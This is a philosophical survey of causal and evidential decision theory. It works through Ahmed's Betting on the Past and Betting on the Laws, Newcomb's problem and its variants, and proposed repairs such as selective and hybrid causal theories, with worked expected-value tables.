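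The two theories can disagree even if she isn't certain of determinism. With credence d in determinism, V is still −1 for Bet 1 and is 11d − 10 for Bet 2. Bet 2 has the higher V when d is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Below that, evidential theorists recommend Bet 1 too.

A causal theorist might reply that if the past fixes what Suzie does, she isn't really choosing, so decision theory doesn't apply to her. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws are chancy. Let Q be a proposition about the remote past, and suppose that, given the laws, Suzie's credence in Q is 0.2 if she takes the first of two new bets and 0.8 if she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first bet is better by $2 whether or not Q is true, so it has the higher U. Its V is −$0.20, against +$0.20 for the second.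 Nothing fixes her choice in this version, so the causal theorist's reply would have to exclude agents under chancy laws as well. Ahmed adds that decision theory is meant to apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not those decisions are free.

### A bet against itself, or against the laws

Kment likens Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet. P is true if and only if the past and the laws determine that Suzie takes Bet 2. Since she is certain of determinism, she is certain that this holds if and only if she takes Bet 2. Since there are only two bets, she takes Bet 2 if and only if she doesn't take Bet 1. So in every circumstance she thinks possible, Bet 1 is a winning bet only when she hasn't taken it, which makes it the refusal bet with a $10 prize that Billie will never have to pay.

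Billie could raise the prize to a million dollars at no risk. V would stay at −1, but U would rise with the prize as long as Suzie gave P any credence.

Causal theorists can resist the substitution. They care about what would happen if Suzie chose differently, and if P is true, the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 is one where she wins $10. She is certain that this world isn't actual, but causal theorists already give weight to such worlds. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal theorist who thinks the predictor is infallible still gives weight to leaving with $1,001,000.

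Ahmed has a way of making that weight look strange. Let N stand for the claim that nothing has ever broken the actual laws of nature and nothing will break them in the next five minutes. Suppose Suzie takes Bet 1. If that is what she actually does, N is true, P is false, and she loses a dollar. If it isn't, then the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 contains a small miracle, so N is false there, P is true, and she wins $10. The same reasoning works for Bet 2, with the results reversed. At the worlds that matter to a causal theorist, the payoffs are therefore these:

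| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is now a bet that the laws of nature will fail within five minutes, and Suzie is certain that they won't.

This is a vivid way to put the point, but it doesn't give a causal theorist a new reason to change her mind. On her account, whether N would be true depends on what Suzie does. If the past and the laws determine that Suzie takes Bet 2, then N would be false if she took Bet 1. So a causal theorist can't weight the new table by Suzie's plain credence in N, any more than she could use plain credences for the acceptance bet. When she weights it correctly, she gets 11Cr(P) − 1 for Bet 1, as before. The new table does show that the whole attraction of Bet 1 comes from worlds that break the actual laws, since in the other worlds it only loses a dollar.

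### Choosing between whole histories

In Ahmed's book, Suzie is choosing between a world where P was always true and a world where it was always false. In each world, the past leads to what she does under laws that hold without exception. Her options therefore have different pasts, whereas people usually picture a decision as a choice between several futures that share one past.

On this picture, Suzie doesn't change the past. Whichever world is actual has had the same past throughout, and P never switches from false to true. For most choices, the pasts would differ only in tiny arrangements of particles that nobody cares about, so people lose nothing by imagining a single past that forks into different futures. But Billie has attached money to one of these differences, so Suzie has to care about it.

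Causal theorists hold the past fixed and allow a small break in the laws, whereas Ahmed holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary with the choice. An evidential theorist can do this without a theory of counterfactuals, because V uses only Suzie's credences about the world she is actually in.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* ends by comparing the causal theorist's mistake to a foolish bet on tennis. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Their next match is on clay. It would be foolish to back Federer because of the 95%, since you know something more specific. Ahmed thinks causal theorists make a similar error when they rank Suzie's bets by how they do across a neighbourhood of worlds, even though she knows how they do in the actual one.

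Ahmed's tennis comparison is less neutral than it sounds. Clay-court matches are the relevant ones because the next match is on clay. A causal theorist agrees that Suzie will be paid in the actual world, but thinks that judging her choice also means asking how she would have fared had she chosen differently, and the tennis example doesn't show that this is wrong.

Another possibility is that Suzie does affect the past. On the agency theory of causation, a cause is essentially something a free agent can use to manipulate other things. The correlation between Suzie's hand movement and the ancient state of the world holds even if we suppose that she moves her hand freely, so her movement counts as a cause of that state. Causal theorists who accept this can recommend Bet 2. Ahmed doubts that a theory on which every act causes its own determining causes is about causation at all. But he has no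 further objection to someone who accepts it, and is content to have shown that causal decision theory is true only if everything we do influences the distant past.

### The likeness to Newcomb's problem

The case may prove less than Ahmed wants, because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, brings this out with a variant called Newcomb on the past. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with certain deterministic laws, entails that you raise your hand now. You very much want H to be true, and you would slightly prefer not to raise your hand. If H is worth a million to you and keeping your hand down is worth a thousand, the table looks like this:

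| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Keep it down | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem. You are certain that you have no influence over H, and keeping your hand down is better in both columns. As Elga sees it, people who take both boxes for that reason are under pressure to keep their hands down. (Elga combines this case with Betting on the Laws, another of Ahmed's examples, in a proof that no theory in a very broad class can respect both this dominance reasoning and an obvious verdict about the other case.)

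We can turn Betting on the Past into Newcomb's problem by adding $10 to every payoff, which affects neither theory's ranking. Bet 2 then pays $11 or nothing, and Bet 1 pays $20 or $9. These are the payoffs of a Newcomb problem with an infallible predictor, $11 or nothing in the opaque box, and $9 in the transparent one. Taking one box is certain to yield $11, and taking both, $9. It is hard to feel outraged by someone who takes both boxes here. Part of the force of Ahmed's example may come from placing zero between the two results, so that one bet is a sure win and the other a sure loss.

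The argument from a well-informed friend also applies here, with a complication. A friend who knew whether P was true would advise Bet 1 in either case. But if P is true, Suzie won't follow that advice, because the past and the laws have determined that she takes Bet 2. If P is false, she will take Bet 1 whatever the friend says. Taking the advice wins her no money in any circumstance she thinks possible.

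Ahmed expected the comparison with Newcomb's problem and has two replies. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even with an infallible predictor, but everyone he tried his own case on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, who insisted that their theory didn't really recommend Bet 1. Second, he argues that only a "space cadet", in Richard Jeffrey's phrase, could believe in a supernatural predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, so causal theorists can't dismiss bad advice to determinists as a problem for science fiction.

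The second reply seems right, but the survey is weak evidence. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that people are answering an easier question. If P is the claim that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so causal theorists also recommend Bet 2. Moreover, Billie can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he presumably settles the bet by watching Suzie's hand. Her winnings then depend on her hand, which she controls, and Bet 2 is again right on either theory.

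Ahmed can avoid both problems by removing the bookmaker. Suppose you strongly want the remote past to have been the kind that leads you to lower your hand, and mildly want to raise it. Schwarz finds this version very like Newcomb's problem, since the ancient state of the world is in effect a prediction. He is inclined to raise his hand, but doesn't claim to have a strong intuition about the case. Few people could have one about such a desire, so this version is a poor basis for a refutation.

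### The baseball gambler

The other main argument for the evidential view appeals to results. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a recent version from Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem do better on average than people who take both, and that everyone can see this in advance, so causal theorists are committed to an option that foreseeably does worse. The argument applies equally to Bet 1. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gives the standard answer for Newcomb's problem, which is that two-boxers never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it.

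Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, responds with a case in which it is evidential agents who end up poor. Mary must bet on one team in each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

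Without further information, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2, or 70 cents, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth minus 70 cents. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of her choices and the games tells her whether she will win the bet.

| Announcement | V of betting on the Yankees | V of betting on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

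An evidential agent would rather win two dollars than one if she is going to win, and would rather lose one than two if she is going to lose, so she backs the weaker team every time. If the Yankees win 90% of the games, she loses an average of 70 cents per bet. According to Arntzenius, a causal agent ignores the announcements, always backs the Yankees, and gains an average of 70 cents.

The causal agent's profit depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the agent has no credences about which bet he will make. Suppose instead that he has credence b that he will back the Yankees. When he hears that he will lose, his credence that the Red Sox will win must also be b, since a losing bettor has backed the Yankees exactly when the Red Sox win. The U of betting on the Yankees is then 1 − 3b, and that of betting on the Red Sox is 3b − 1. If he starts out sure that he will back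 the Yankees, he becomes sure that the Red Sox will win, and he has reason to switch. As he leans towards the Red Sox, he gets reason to switch back. The determined-refusal bet has the same instability. A causal agent with opinions about his own choices can't simply ignore the announcements.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, make two objections to the example. The first is that it is subtly incoherent. They draw here on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that present acts influence the past. The second is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of bets.

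The second objection separates the occasions when the predictor says "you will win" from the rest. In the first group, everyone who backs the Red Sox gets $2, and everyone who backs the Yankees gets $1. In the second, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. So Red Sox backers are a dollar better off in each group. They do worse overall only because nine tenths of their bets are in the losing group, while nine tenths of the Yankees backers' bets are in the winning group. When Mary chooses, she already knows which group she is in, so she can foresee, given her evidence, that backing the Red Sox will leave her better off.

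In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Schwarz accepts that evidential agents don't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but asks why that sense is the relevant one. He argues that sorting bets by what the agent knows and comparing averages is close to assuming that she should maximize V. He would instead sort people by the relevant facts outside their control. In Newcomb's problem, among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. He admits that he can't justify this way of sorting without begging the question either, and concludes that such arguments always beg it.

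That seems fair for Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where both groups include both kinds of chooser. Betting on the Past is a harder case for causal theorists. If determinism is true, everyone whose past determined Bet 2 takes Bet 2, and everyone else takes Bet 1. Sorting people by the facts outside their control therefore gives groups in which everyone takes the same bet. A causal theorist who thinks Bet 1 is the better choice has to compare its takers with people who had the same past but took Bet 2, and there are no such people.

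However, evidential theorists can't defend their theory solely by how much its followers earn. Ian Wells had already described a game in which evidential theorists predictably earn less than causal theorists, and Weatherson adds a signalling game in which they average 42 while followers of one causal theory average 127.

### Managing the news

Lewis's best-known complaint about evidential decision theory, from 1981, is that its supporters recommend "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under this policy, a person chooses an act because it would be a welcome sign, even though the act does not affect what it is a sign of.

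Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, explains the complaint with a simpler case than Newcomb's problem. You may take the left box or the right box, and their contents are the same. If an infallible predictor expected you to go left, both boxes contain $100. If she expected you to go right, both contain $10. V is 100 for left and 10 for right, so an evidential agent would pay up to $90 to go left. On the causal view, the two options are equally good.

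Gallow thinks the appeal of the left-hand box comes from an illusion. As you lean left, you become more confident that there is $100 in the boxes. You control that confidence, and it is easy to mistake this for control over the money. The illusion disappears if you watch someone else choose. If you can see $100 in both boxes and your friend pays $90 to go left, you can see that she could have taken $100 from the other box for free.

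An evidential theorist can defend the friend. If she had gone right for free, there would have been no $100 to see, or at least nobody who goes right ever finds it. Someone who pays $50 to go left leaves with $50, and someone who goes right leaves with $10. She wants money, and she cares about the news only because it is about how much she will get. Gallow recognizes that not everyone will draw the causal lesson from the case.

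Managing the news can also lead people to avoid information. In an example from Arntzenius, Mary types her choice in a small Newcomb problem into a computer. The first box holds $1 and the second holds $10 or nothing. The predictor is 90% reliable, so V is 9 for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both. She then sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. Whatever she sees, she will wish that she had chosen both (assuming she has become a little unsure which choice she typed). She knows this before she types, but on the evidential view she ought to choose only the second box anyway.

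Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, take this further with a Newcomb problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. If she looks, she will take both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw that will have left the opaque box empty. So an evidential agent pays not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this the worst sort of news management, because the dollar stops her later self from making a choice she now expects to regret.

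Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that evidential theorists mismanage the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice there, and other theories recommend taking one box for other reasons. Functional decision theorists, for example, ask what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output, and they think the predictor's forecast depends on that output. So Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case.

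Kidnappers hold John and toss a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sits through two rounds with a coloured light. In each round the light is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

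If he doesn't pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he does pay, either both lights were red or a green light came before the red one. If both were red, the second was rigged, and the first still makes torture 90% likely. If green came first, the two lights cancel out, and torture is 50% likely. So given that he pays, his credence in torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so V favours paying. But paying doesn't affect the coin. It only makes red lights less informative, and no later decision depends on what he believes.

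According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed had already argued that the ostrich is the wrong comparison. In his view, a theory would be objectionable if it recommended taking a pill that makes you believe everything is fine, but evidential theorists don't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but think that paying for the light is a separate mistake.

Their calculation depends on an assumption about how John should respond to evidence when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that he should treat seeing red now as evidence only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument fails on this view, because John's credence in torture is no lower given that he pays.

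If the coin landed tails, a prisoner sees at least one red light 99% of the time, and if it landed heads, 19% of the time. Paying can't affect this, since nobody can pay until he has seen a red light. So among all the prisoners who ever see one, about 84% face torture whether or not they pay, and those who pay are also a dollar or two poorer. An evidential theorist who wants to avoid recommending the payment therefore has good reason to adopt the view of evidence that gives John a credence of 0.84 whether or not he pays. She doesn't need that view for Betting on the Past, where everyone who takes Bet 2 leaves with an extra dollar.

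## Causal theories revised for choices fixed by the past

Many causal decision theorists want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and also take Bet 2, the winning bet, in Betting on the Past. The standard causal theory supports only the first choice. To justify both, they have to find a difference between the two cases that matters to rational choice. They also have to account for another of Ahmed's examples, in which the bet is on the laws of nature.

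### Betting on the Laws

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) use a version of the example in which a scientist is finishing a paper on whether a certain system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. Her evidence for L is excellent, and her credence in it is just short of 1. Her paper must conclude by either endorsing or denying L. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1 to her, while being wrong is worth 0. Nothing she writes affects whether L is true, so she should clearly endorse it.

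The standard causal theory permits her to deny L. If L is true and she endorses it, then L and the past determined that she would. In the nearest world where she denies L, the past is the same until a small miracle, so L is false there and her denial is correct. She would therefore have been right either way. If L is true and she denies it, she is wrong, but she would also have been wrong if she had endorsed it, because a miracle would have made L false. If L is false, we assume that it would be false whatever she wrote.

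| | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | right | right |
| L is true and she denies it | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | wrong | right |

Denying L never does worse than endorsing it, and in the last row it does better. If her credence in L is 0.95, her act-credence for endorsing it is 0.9, and the two are independent, then the U of endorsing is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the U of denying is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905. The gap always equals her credence that L is false, so further deliberation can't close it. The V of endorsing is 0.95 and the V of denying is 0.05, which is the sensible answer.

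A causal theorist can defend taking Bet 1 in Betting on the Past as another case of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That defence isn't available here, because nobody thinks the reasons for taking both boxes are reasons to deny a well-supported theory.

One response is to change the counterfactuals. If the nearest world where the scientist denies L keeps the actual laws and has a slightly different past, then L is true there and her denial is wrong. This account also favours Bet 2 in Betting on the Past. But the problem returns in Kment's companion bet. This bet is on the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, and the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday together determine that you keep your arm down. The payoffs are the same as in Betting on the Past, and keeping your arm down is the winning side. If the laws would have been the same whatever you did, your choice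 makes no difference to whether this proposition is true, and U again favours the side that can only lose.

### One set of credences, two problems

Elga proves that no choice of counterfactuals will solve the problem. His proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes the option. Evidential theorists suppose an option by conditionalizing on it, and Gibbard and Harper do so with counterfactuals. Elga requires only that supposing an option yields a probability function that gives the option probability 1.

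He applies any such theory to two problems. You have the same credences in both, and the same two options, raising your hand or keeping it down. In the first problem, raising your hand endorses L and keeping it down denies L. In the second, Newcomb on the past, you get a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T if you keep your hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that you raise your hand.

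If L is true, H must be true when you raise your hand and false when you keep it down. Each row of the probability table therefore contains a zero.

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | p | q | 0 | r |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | x | y | z |

In the first problem, raising your hand is worth p, the probability that L is true on the supposition that you raise it. Keeping it down is worth x + z, the probability that L is false. To endorse L, you need p > x + z.

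In the second problem, raising your hand is worth M(p + q) and keeping it down is worth Mx + T. A two-boxer keeps her hand down however large M is and however small T is. If p + q were greater than x, a large enough M would make raising it better, so p + q must be at most x, and therefore p must be too. But the first problem required p to be greater than x + z, which is at least x, so no theory of this kind gives both answers.

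The table yields a second result, which Elga derives with an argument in the spirit of Toby Solomon's work. Causal theorists like to hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence, which here includes both the past and the laws. If your credence in L is above one half, no way of supposing your options can hold both fixed. Holding L fixed makes both p and y equal to Cr(L). Holding H fixed makes x equal to p + q, so x is at least Cr(L) too. Then x and y are both above one half, and the second row adds up to more than 1.

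At least one of these claims must be rejected, and Elga describes several options without choosing one. Some philosophers regard laws as no more than summaries of what happens, and on that view your choice might influence which laws hold. Someone who lets the past vary with the choice can reject two-boxing in Newcomb on the past and attribute any discomfort to the agent's strange desires. The proof doesn't cover Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both answers, but Elga and Kment both cite apparent counterexamples to that theory.

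### Credences that move with the prizes

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. The proof uses the same credences in both problems. An agent who deliberates in the way Skyrms describes may start both problems with the same credences, but the prizes can shift those credences in different directions before she acts.

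In Fusco's example, a man who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted he would go. His credence that he will stay is 0.75, so staying has a U of about $7.50 and going has a U of about $3.75. Deliberation makes him increasingly confident that he will stay.

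In a second problem, he starts with the same credences, but a different predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she predicted that he would stay. He can collect $5 in Secaucus if he goes. This is a Newcomb problem, so he goes. No single set of credences supports both choices, but he doesn't need one, because by the time he acts he is confident of staying in the first problem and of going in the second.

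Elga could reply by having the agent face both problems at once. Fusco points out that the prizes then add up.

| | Predicted to stay | Predicted to go |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither option dominates here, so causal theorists have no prior commitment to either. The same reasoning applies to Elga's two problems. If keeping your hand down earns $1,000, it dominates betting on L when a correct bet earns $100, but not when a correct bet earns $2,000.

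This weakens the proof as an objection to causal decision theory, but a causal theorist still needs an account of supposing an option that gives the right answer about the laws. On Lewis's counterfactuals, denying L has the higher U whatever the scientist's act-credence, so changing that credence won't lead her to endorse L. Fusco grants from the start that endorsing L is right and says very little about how supposing an option works.

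The answer also doesn't help with Betting on the Past, where Bet 1 has the higher U at every act-credence. Fusco's own version of the theory permits any ratifiable act, and both accepting and declining the determined-acceptance bet are ratifiable. An agent who starts at a = 0.1 may therefore reason her way to accepting, which Skyrms's deliberator can't do, but she may also turn down the free dollar.

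### Are these decisions at all?

Some causal theorists reply, as Ahmed anticipated, that these cases aren't real choices and so fall outside decision theory. Suppose you are nearly certain of L, and let H be a proposition about the ancient past that, together with L, determines that you take Bet 2. If L is true and H is false, it is determined that you take Bet 1. The full decision table for Betting on the Past then has some empty cells.

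| | H and L | L, not H | H, not L | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | | −$1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | | +$1 | −$10 |

In each of the first two columns, only one bet is possible. Joyce discussed this table in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) quotes his view that someone who deliberates with states that each entail a single act "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". On this view, she is trying to find out what she will do and has nothing left to decide.

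Joyce doesn't think determinism makes every choice unreal. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, and both options are possible in each. Trouble arises when the payoffs depend on the facts that fix the choice, because the states must then include those facts. According to McNamara, Solomon also doubts that such cases are genuine decisions, on the grounds that nobody who faces one can see herself as free.

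Kment reports that Joyce thinks an agent who gives some credence to L being false should consider only the columns where she has a real choice. Bet 1 does better in both of these columns, so she should take it. The causal dominance argument still holds, but an agent who follows it will take the bet that will almost certainly lose her a dollar.

The determined-acceptance bet shows what this costs. If the agent is certain of determinism, the table has only one entry in each column.

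| | Past and laws determine that she accepts | Past and laws determine that she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$1 | |
| Decline | | $0 |

On Joyce's view she has no decision to make, so decision theory has no advice for her. If she is only 99% sure of determinism, then by the same reasoning she should consider only the remaining 1% case, in which nothing determines her acceptance and she would lose the bet. She should therefore decline, even though she is 99% sure that she will win if she accepts. Kment objects to a similar result with higher stakes. An agent who is very confident of determinism can bet on it or against it. If she bets on it, she wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she wins $1 if determinism is false and loses $1,000,000 if it is true. Joyce's reasoning seems to favour betting against determinism, because that bet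 pays $1 more if determinism is false.

Sandgren and Williamson object that people who believe in determinism can still need advice, and that different people can need different advice. In one of their examples, the past has taken one of three forms.

| | Past 1 (determines option 2) | Past 2 (determines option 1) | Past 3 (determines option 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Option 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

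Barbara is practically certain of past 2, and Ian is practically certain of past 3. It seems clear that Barbara should take option 2 and Ian should take option 1. But if neither of them faces a decision, there is no advice to give either of them about which option to take.

They also ask why caring whether a proposition is true should mean that someone no longer has a choice. Someone who believes in determinism already thinks that the past fixes whether she takes an umbrella, but she still deliberates because she doesn't know which way. If a bookmaker offers her money that depends on that past, she knows no more about it than before and can do whatever she could do before, so it is hard to see how his offer could deprive her of a choice.

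Fusco has some sympathy with Joyce, but thinks a deliberating agent can usually raise her confidence in any of her options at will. So even if one option is impossible, she can choose which one she justifiably believes is impossible. Someone who couldn't do this might well not be deciding anything.

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson prefer to keep the decision and remove some of the outcomes. In their example, Simone is convinced of determinism and has credence 0.99 in a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 to her if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the proposition is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't bet.

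Under standard causal theory, betting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or $9,899.90. But Simone can win the car only if her betting breaks a law of nature. Sandgren and Williamson allow that she might correctly think "if I were to bet, I would win a car", but they deny that this gives her any reason to bet, since she knows she can't lawfully bring that outcome about. They call a choice made in the hope of such an outcome "wishful".

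Their selective causal decision theory has three steps:

1. For each option, cross out the states in which taking it would break the laws.
2. Update the agent's credences in the states on the assumption that none of the crossed-out states is actual.
3. Calculate U for the option with those credences, and choose the option with the highest result.

If X is the proposition that one of the states crossed out for option A is actual, and S ranges over the states, the value of A is:

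Σ Cr(S | not X) · v(A in S)

For Simone's bet, only the state where she loses remains, so betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. In Betting on the Past, the +$10 and −$10 outcomes disappear, leaving −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break the laws, so she crosses out none and takes both boxes. An agent who is certain of determinism accepts the determined-acceptance bet, which is now worth +$1 whatever her act-credence.

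These are also the evidential theorist's values for the two bets. Sandgren and Williamson respond to the suspicion that crossing out a state because it is incompatible with an act just treats the act as evidence. They say they rely on what the agent thinks the laws allow, which she can work out before supposing that she does anything. This distinguishes their theory from evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed has argued that a causal theory must give some weight to worlds that are certainly not actual, but Sandgren and Williamson think a causal theorist can first decide which outcomes to take seriously and then weigh those by what her act would cause.

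Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before she crosses it out. They consider a version of Betting on the Past in which she is only 99% sure that the past determines her bet in the way described. If crossing out requires certainty, she keeps all four outcomes and takes Bet 1. If high credence is enough, she takes Bet 2, but then, at some threshold, a tiny change in her credence will reverse the advice. A third possibility is to cross out an outcome when she knows that it would break the laws.

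The list of states also matters, as the determined-acceptance bet shows. Suppose her credence in determinism is 0.95, independently of her choice, and a is 0.1. If the list has separate states for a determined acceptance, a determined refusal and an undetermined choice, she crosses out accepting in the second state, and accepting is worth about +$0.31. If the list records only whether accepting would win or lose, the losing state includes the undetermined case, where accepting breaks no laws. She therefore can't cross out accepting in the losing state, and accepting is worth −$0.81.

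Kment's objection to the theory has a similar source. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60% chance of landing tails. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if the coin landed heads or if the past and the actual laws determine that you keep your arm down. If you keep your arm down, you win $1 if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws determine that you keep it down. Since you are certain of determinism, you know that if you raise your arm, you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 40% chance. If you keep it down, you win if the coin landed tails, which has a 60% chance. But each option can lawfully win or lose, depending on the coin, so if you cross out only outcomes that no lawful world contains, you cross out nothing and raise your arm. A finer list of states would give the right answer, so defenders of the selective theory need a rule that says how fine the list must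 be.

The theory also doesn't settle Betting on the Laws, for which Williamson and Sandgren propose a separate repair. They use "L is true" and "L is false" as the states, so that endorsing L is worth Cr(L) and denying it is worth 1 − Cr(L). To justify this, they borrow Daniel Nolan's idea that the nearest world where you act differently may be impossible. Such a world has our past and our deterministic laws, which together entail that you endorse L, but you deny L there. The impossibility is small and local, and everything else is as close to normal as possible.

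They instead read the bet as being about whether the actual world obeys L, with "actual" rigid, so that L's truth no longer varies with the choice. Kment says that for versions of the case that don't allow this reading, they deny that it is a genuine decision. This is awkward for them, because their earlier paper argues against that kind of reply to Betting on the Past. Kment also objects that they need two unrelated repairs for what looks like one problem. Impossible worlds alone don't solve Betting on the Past, because with both the past and the laws held fixed, Bet 1 still does better whether or not P is true.

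### Mixing the two theories

Kment offers a single repair for both of Ahmed's cases. He begins by questioning the idea that rational agents try to cause good outcomes. Suppose that pressing your button before 8 p.m. will lead a government department to improve the world tomorrow. You are certain that if you don't, Mary will press hers shortly after 8, with the same result. Pressing yours would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to do it, because the improvement will happen anyway. Kment concludes that you should ask how good the outcome of an option would be, given all the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect. He calls these the unaffected facts, and they include the past and the laws of nature.

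If determinism is true, the unaffected facts are compatible with only one of your options, so the others have no outcome given those facts. Kment therefore proposes that you evaluate each option on the assumption that it is open, meaning compatible with all the unaffected facts. The standard causal theorist instead looks at the nearest world where you take the option, even if some unaffected fact is false there, which Kment considers wishful thinking.

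An agent who is certain of determinism thinks that accepting a bet is open exactly when she accepts it. Assuming that it is open therefore has the same effect as conditionalizing on acceptance, and she ends up with V. An agent who is certain that nothing determines her choice thinks that both options are open, so the assumption changes nothing, and she ends up with U. In between, the value of an option A is an average:

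Cr(Det | A is open) · V(A, given Det) + Cr(not Det | A is open) · U(A, given not Det)

Det is the proposition that the unaffected facts determine what the agent does. The theory recommends Bet 2 in Betting on the Past, and it recommends that an agent who is certain of determinism accept the determined-acceptance bet.

The results are less tidy if she is only nearly certain. Let d be her credence in determinism, and suppose that it is independent of her choice. Accepting is open if the past and the laws determine that she accepts, which has probability da, or if nothing determines what she does, which has probability 1 − d. She wins in the first case and loses in the second, so the value of accepting is:

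(da − (1 − d)) / (da + (1 − d))

With d at 0.95, the three theories value the determined-acceptance bet as follows.

| Act-credence a | U | Hybrid value | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −$0.94 | −$0.27 | +$0.90 |
| 0.1 | −$0.81 | +$0.31 | +$0.90 |
| 0.9 | +$0.71 | +$0.89 | +$0.90 |

She should accept if a is above about 0.053 and decline if it is below. So the hybrid theory still has Decision Dependence, the feature Hare and Hedden object to. Under it, an agent who thinks she is very unlikely to accept should turn down a bet even though she thinks she is 95% likely to win if she takes it. This happens much less often than under standard causal theory, but it seems to be the same mistake.

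Kment accepts a similar result about Betting on the Laws. You have credence 0.6 that L is true and you are determined to deny it, 0.1 that L is true and you are determined to assert it, and 0.3 that L is false and the laws are indeterministic. So you are 70% confident of L. But if asserting L is open, the first possibility is ruled out, and the probability of L is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. If denying L is open, the second is ruled out, and the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or 33%. The hybrid theory therefore recommends denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because supposing that you assert L rules out the possibility that made L likely. But your credence in L conditional on asserting it is still 70% in this example, and people who want to bet sensibly on the laws may feel that they should go by this number.

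A bigger worry for two-boxers is that, according to Kment, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice should take one box, even if the predictor is fallible. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is in the opaque box. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine it, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

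The second difference is nearly a thousand times the first, so even a little credence in determinism can settle what she should do. Suppose she also thinks that she is equally likely to take one box or two, and that these figures hold under each hypothesis. Then she should take one box if her credence in determinism is above about 0.2%. Few people are about 99.8% sure that determinism is false, so the theory would recommend one box to most of the people it was meant for, who want to take both.

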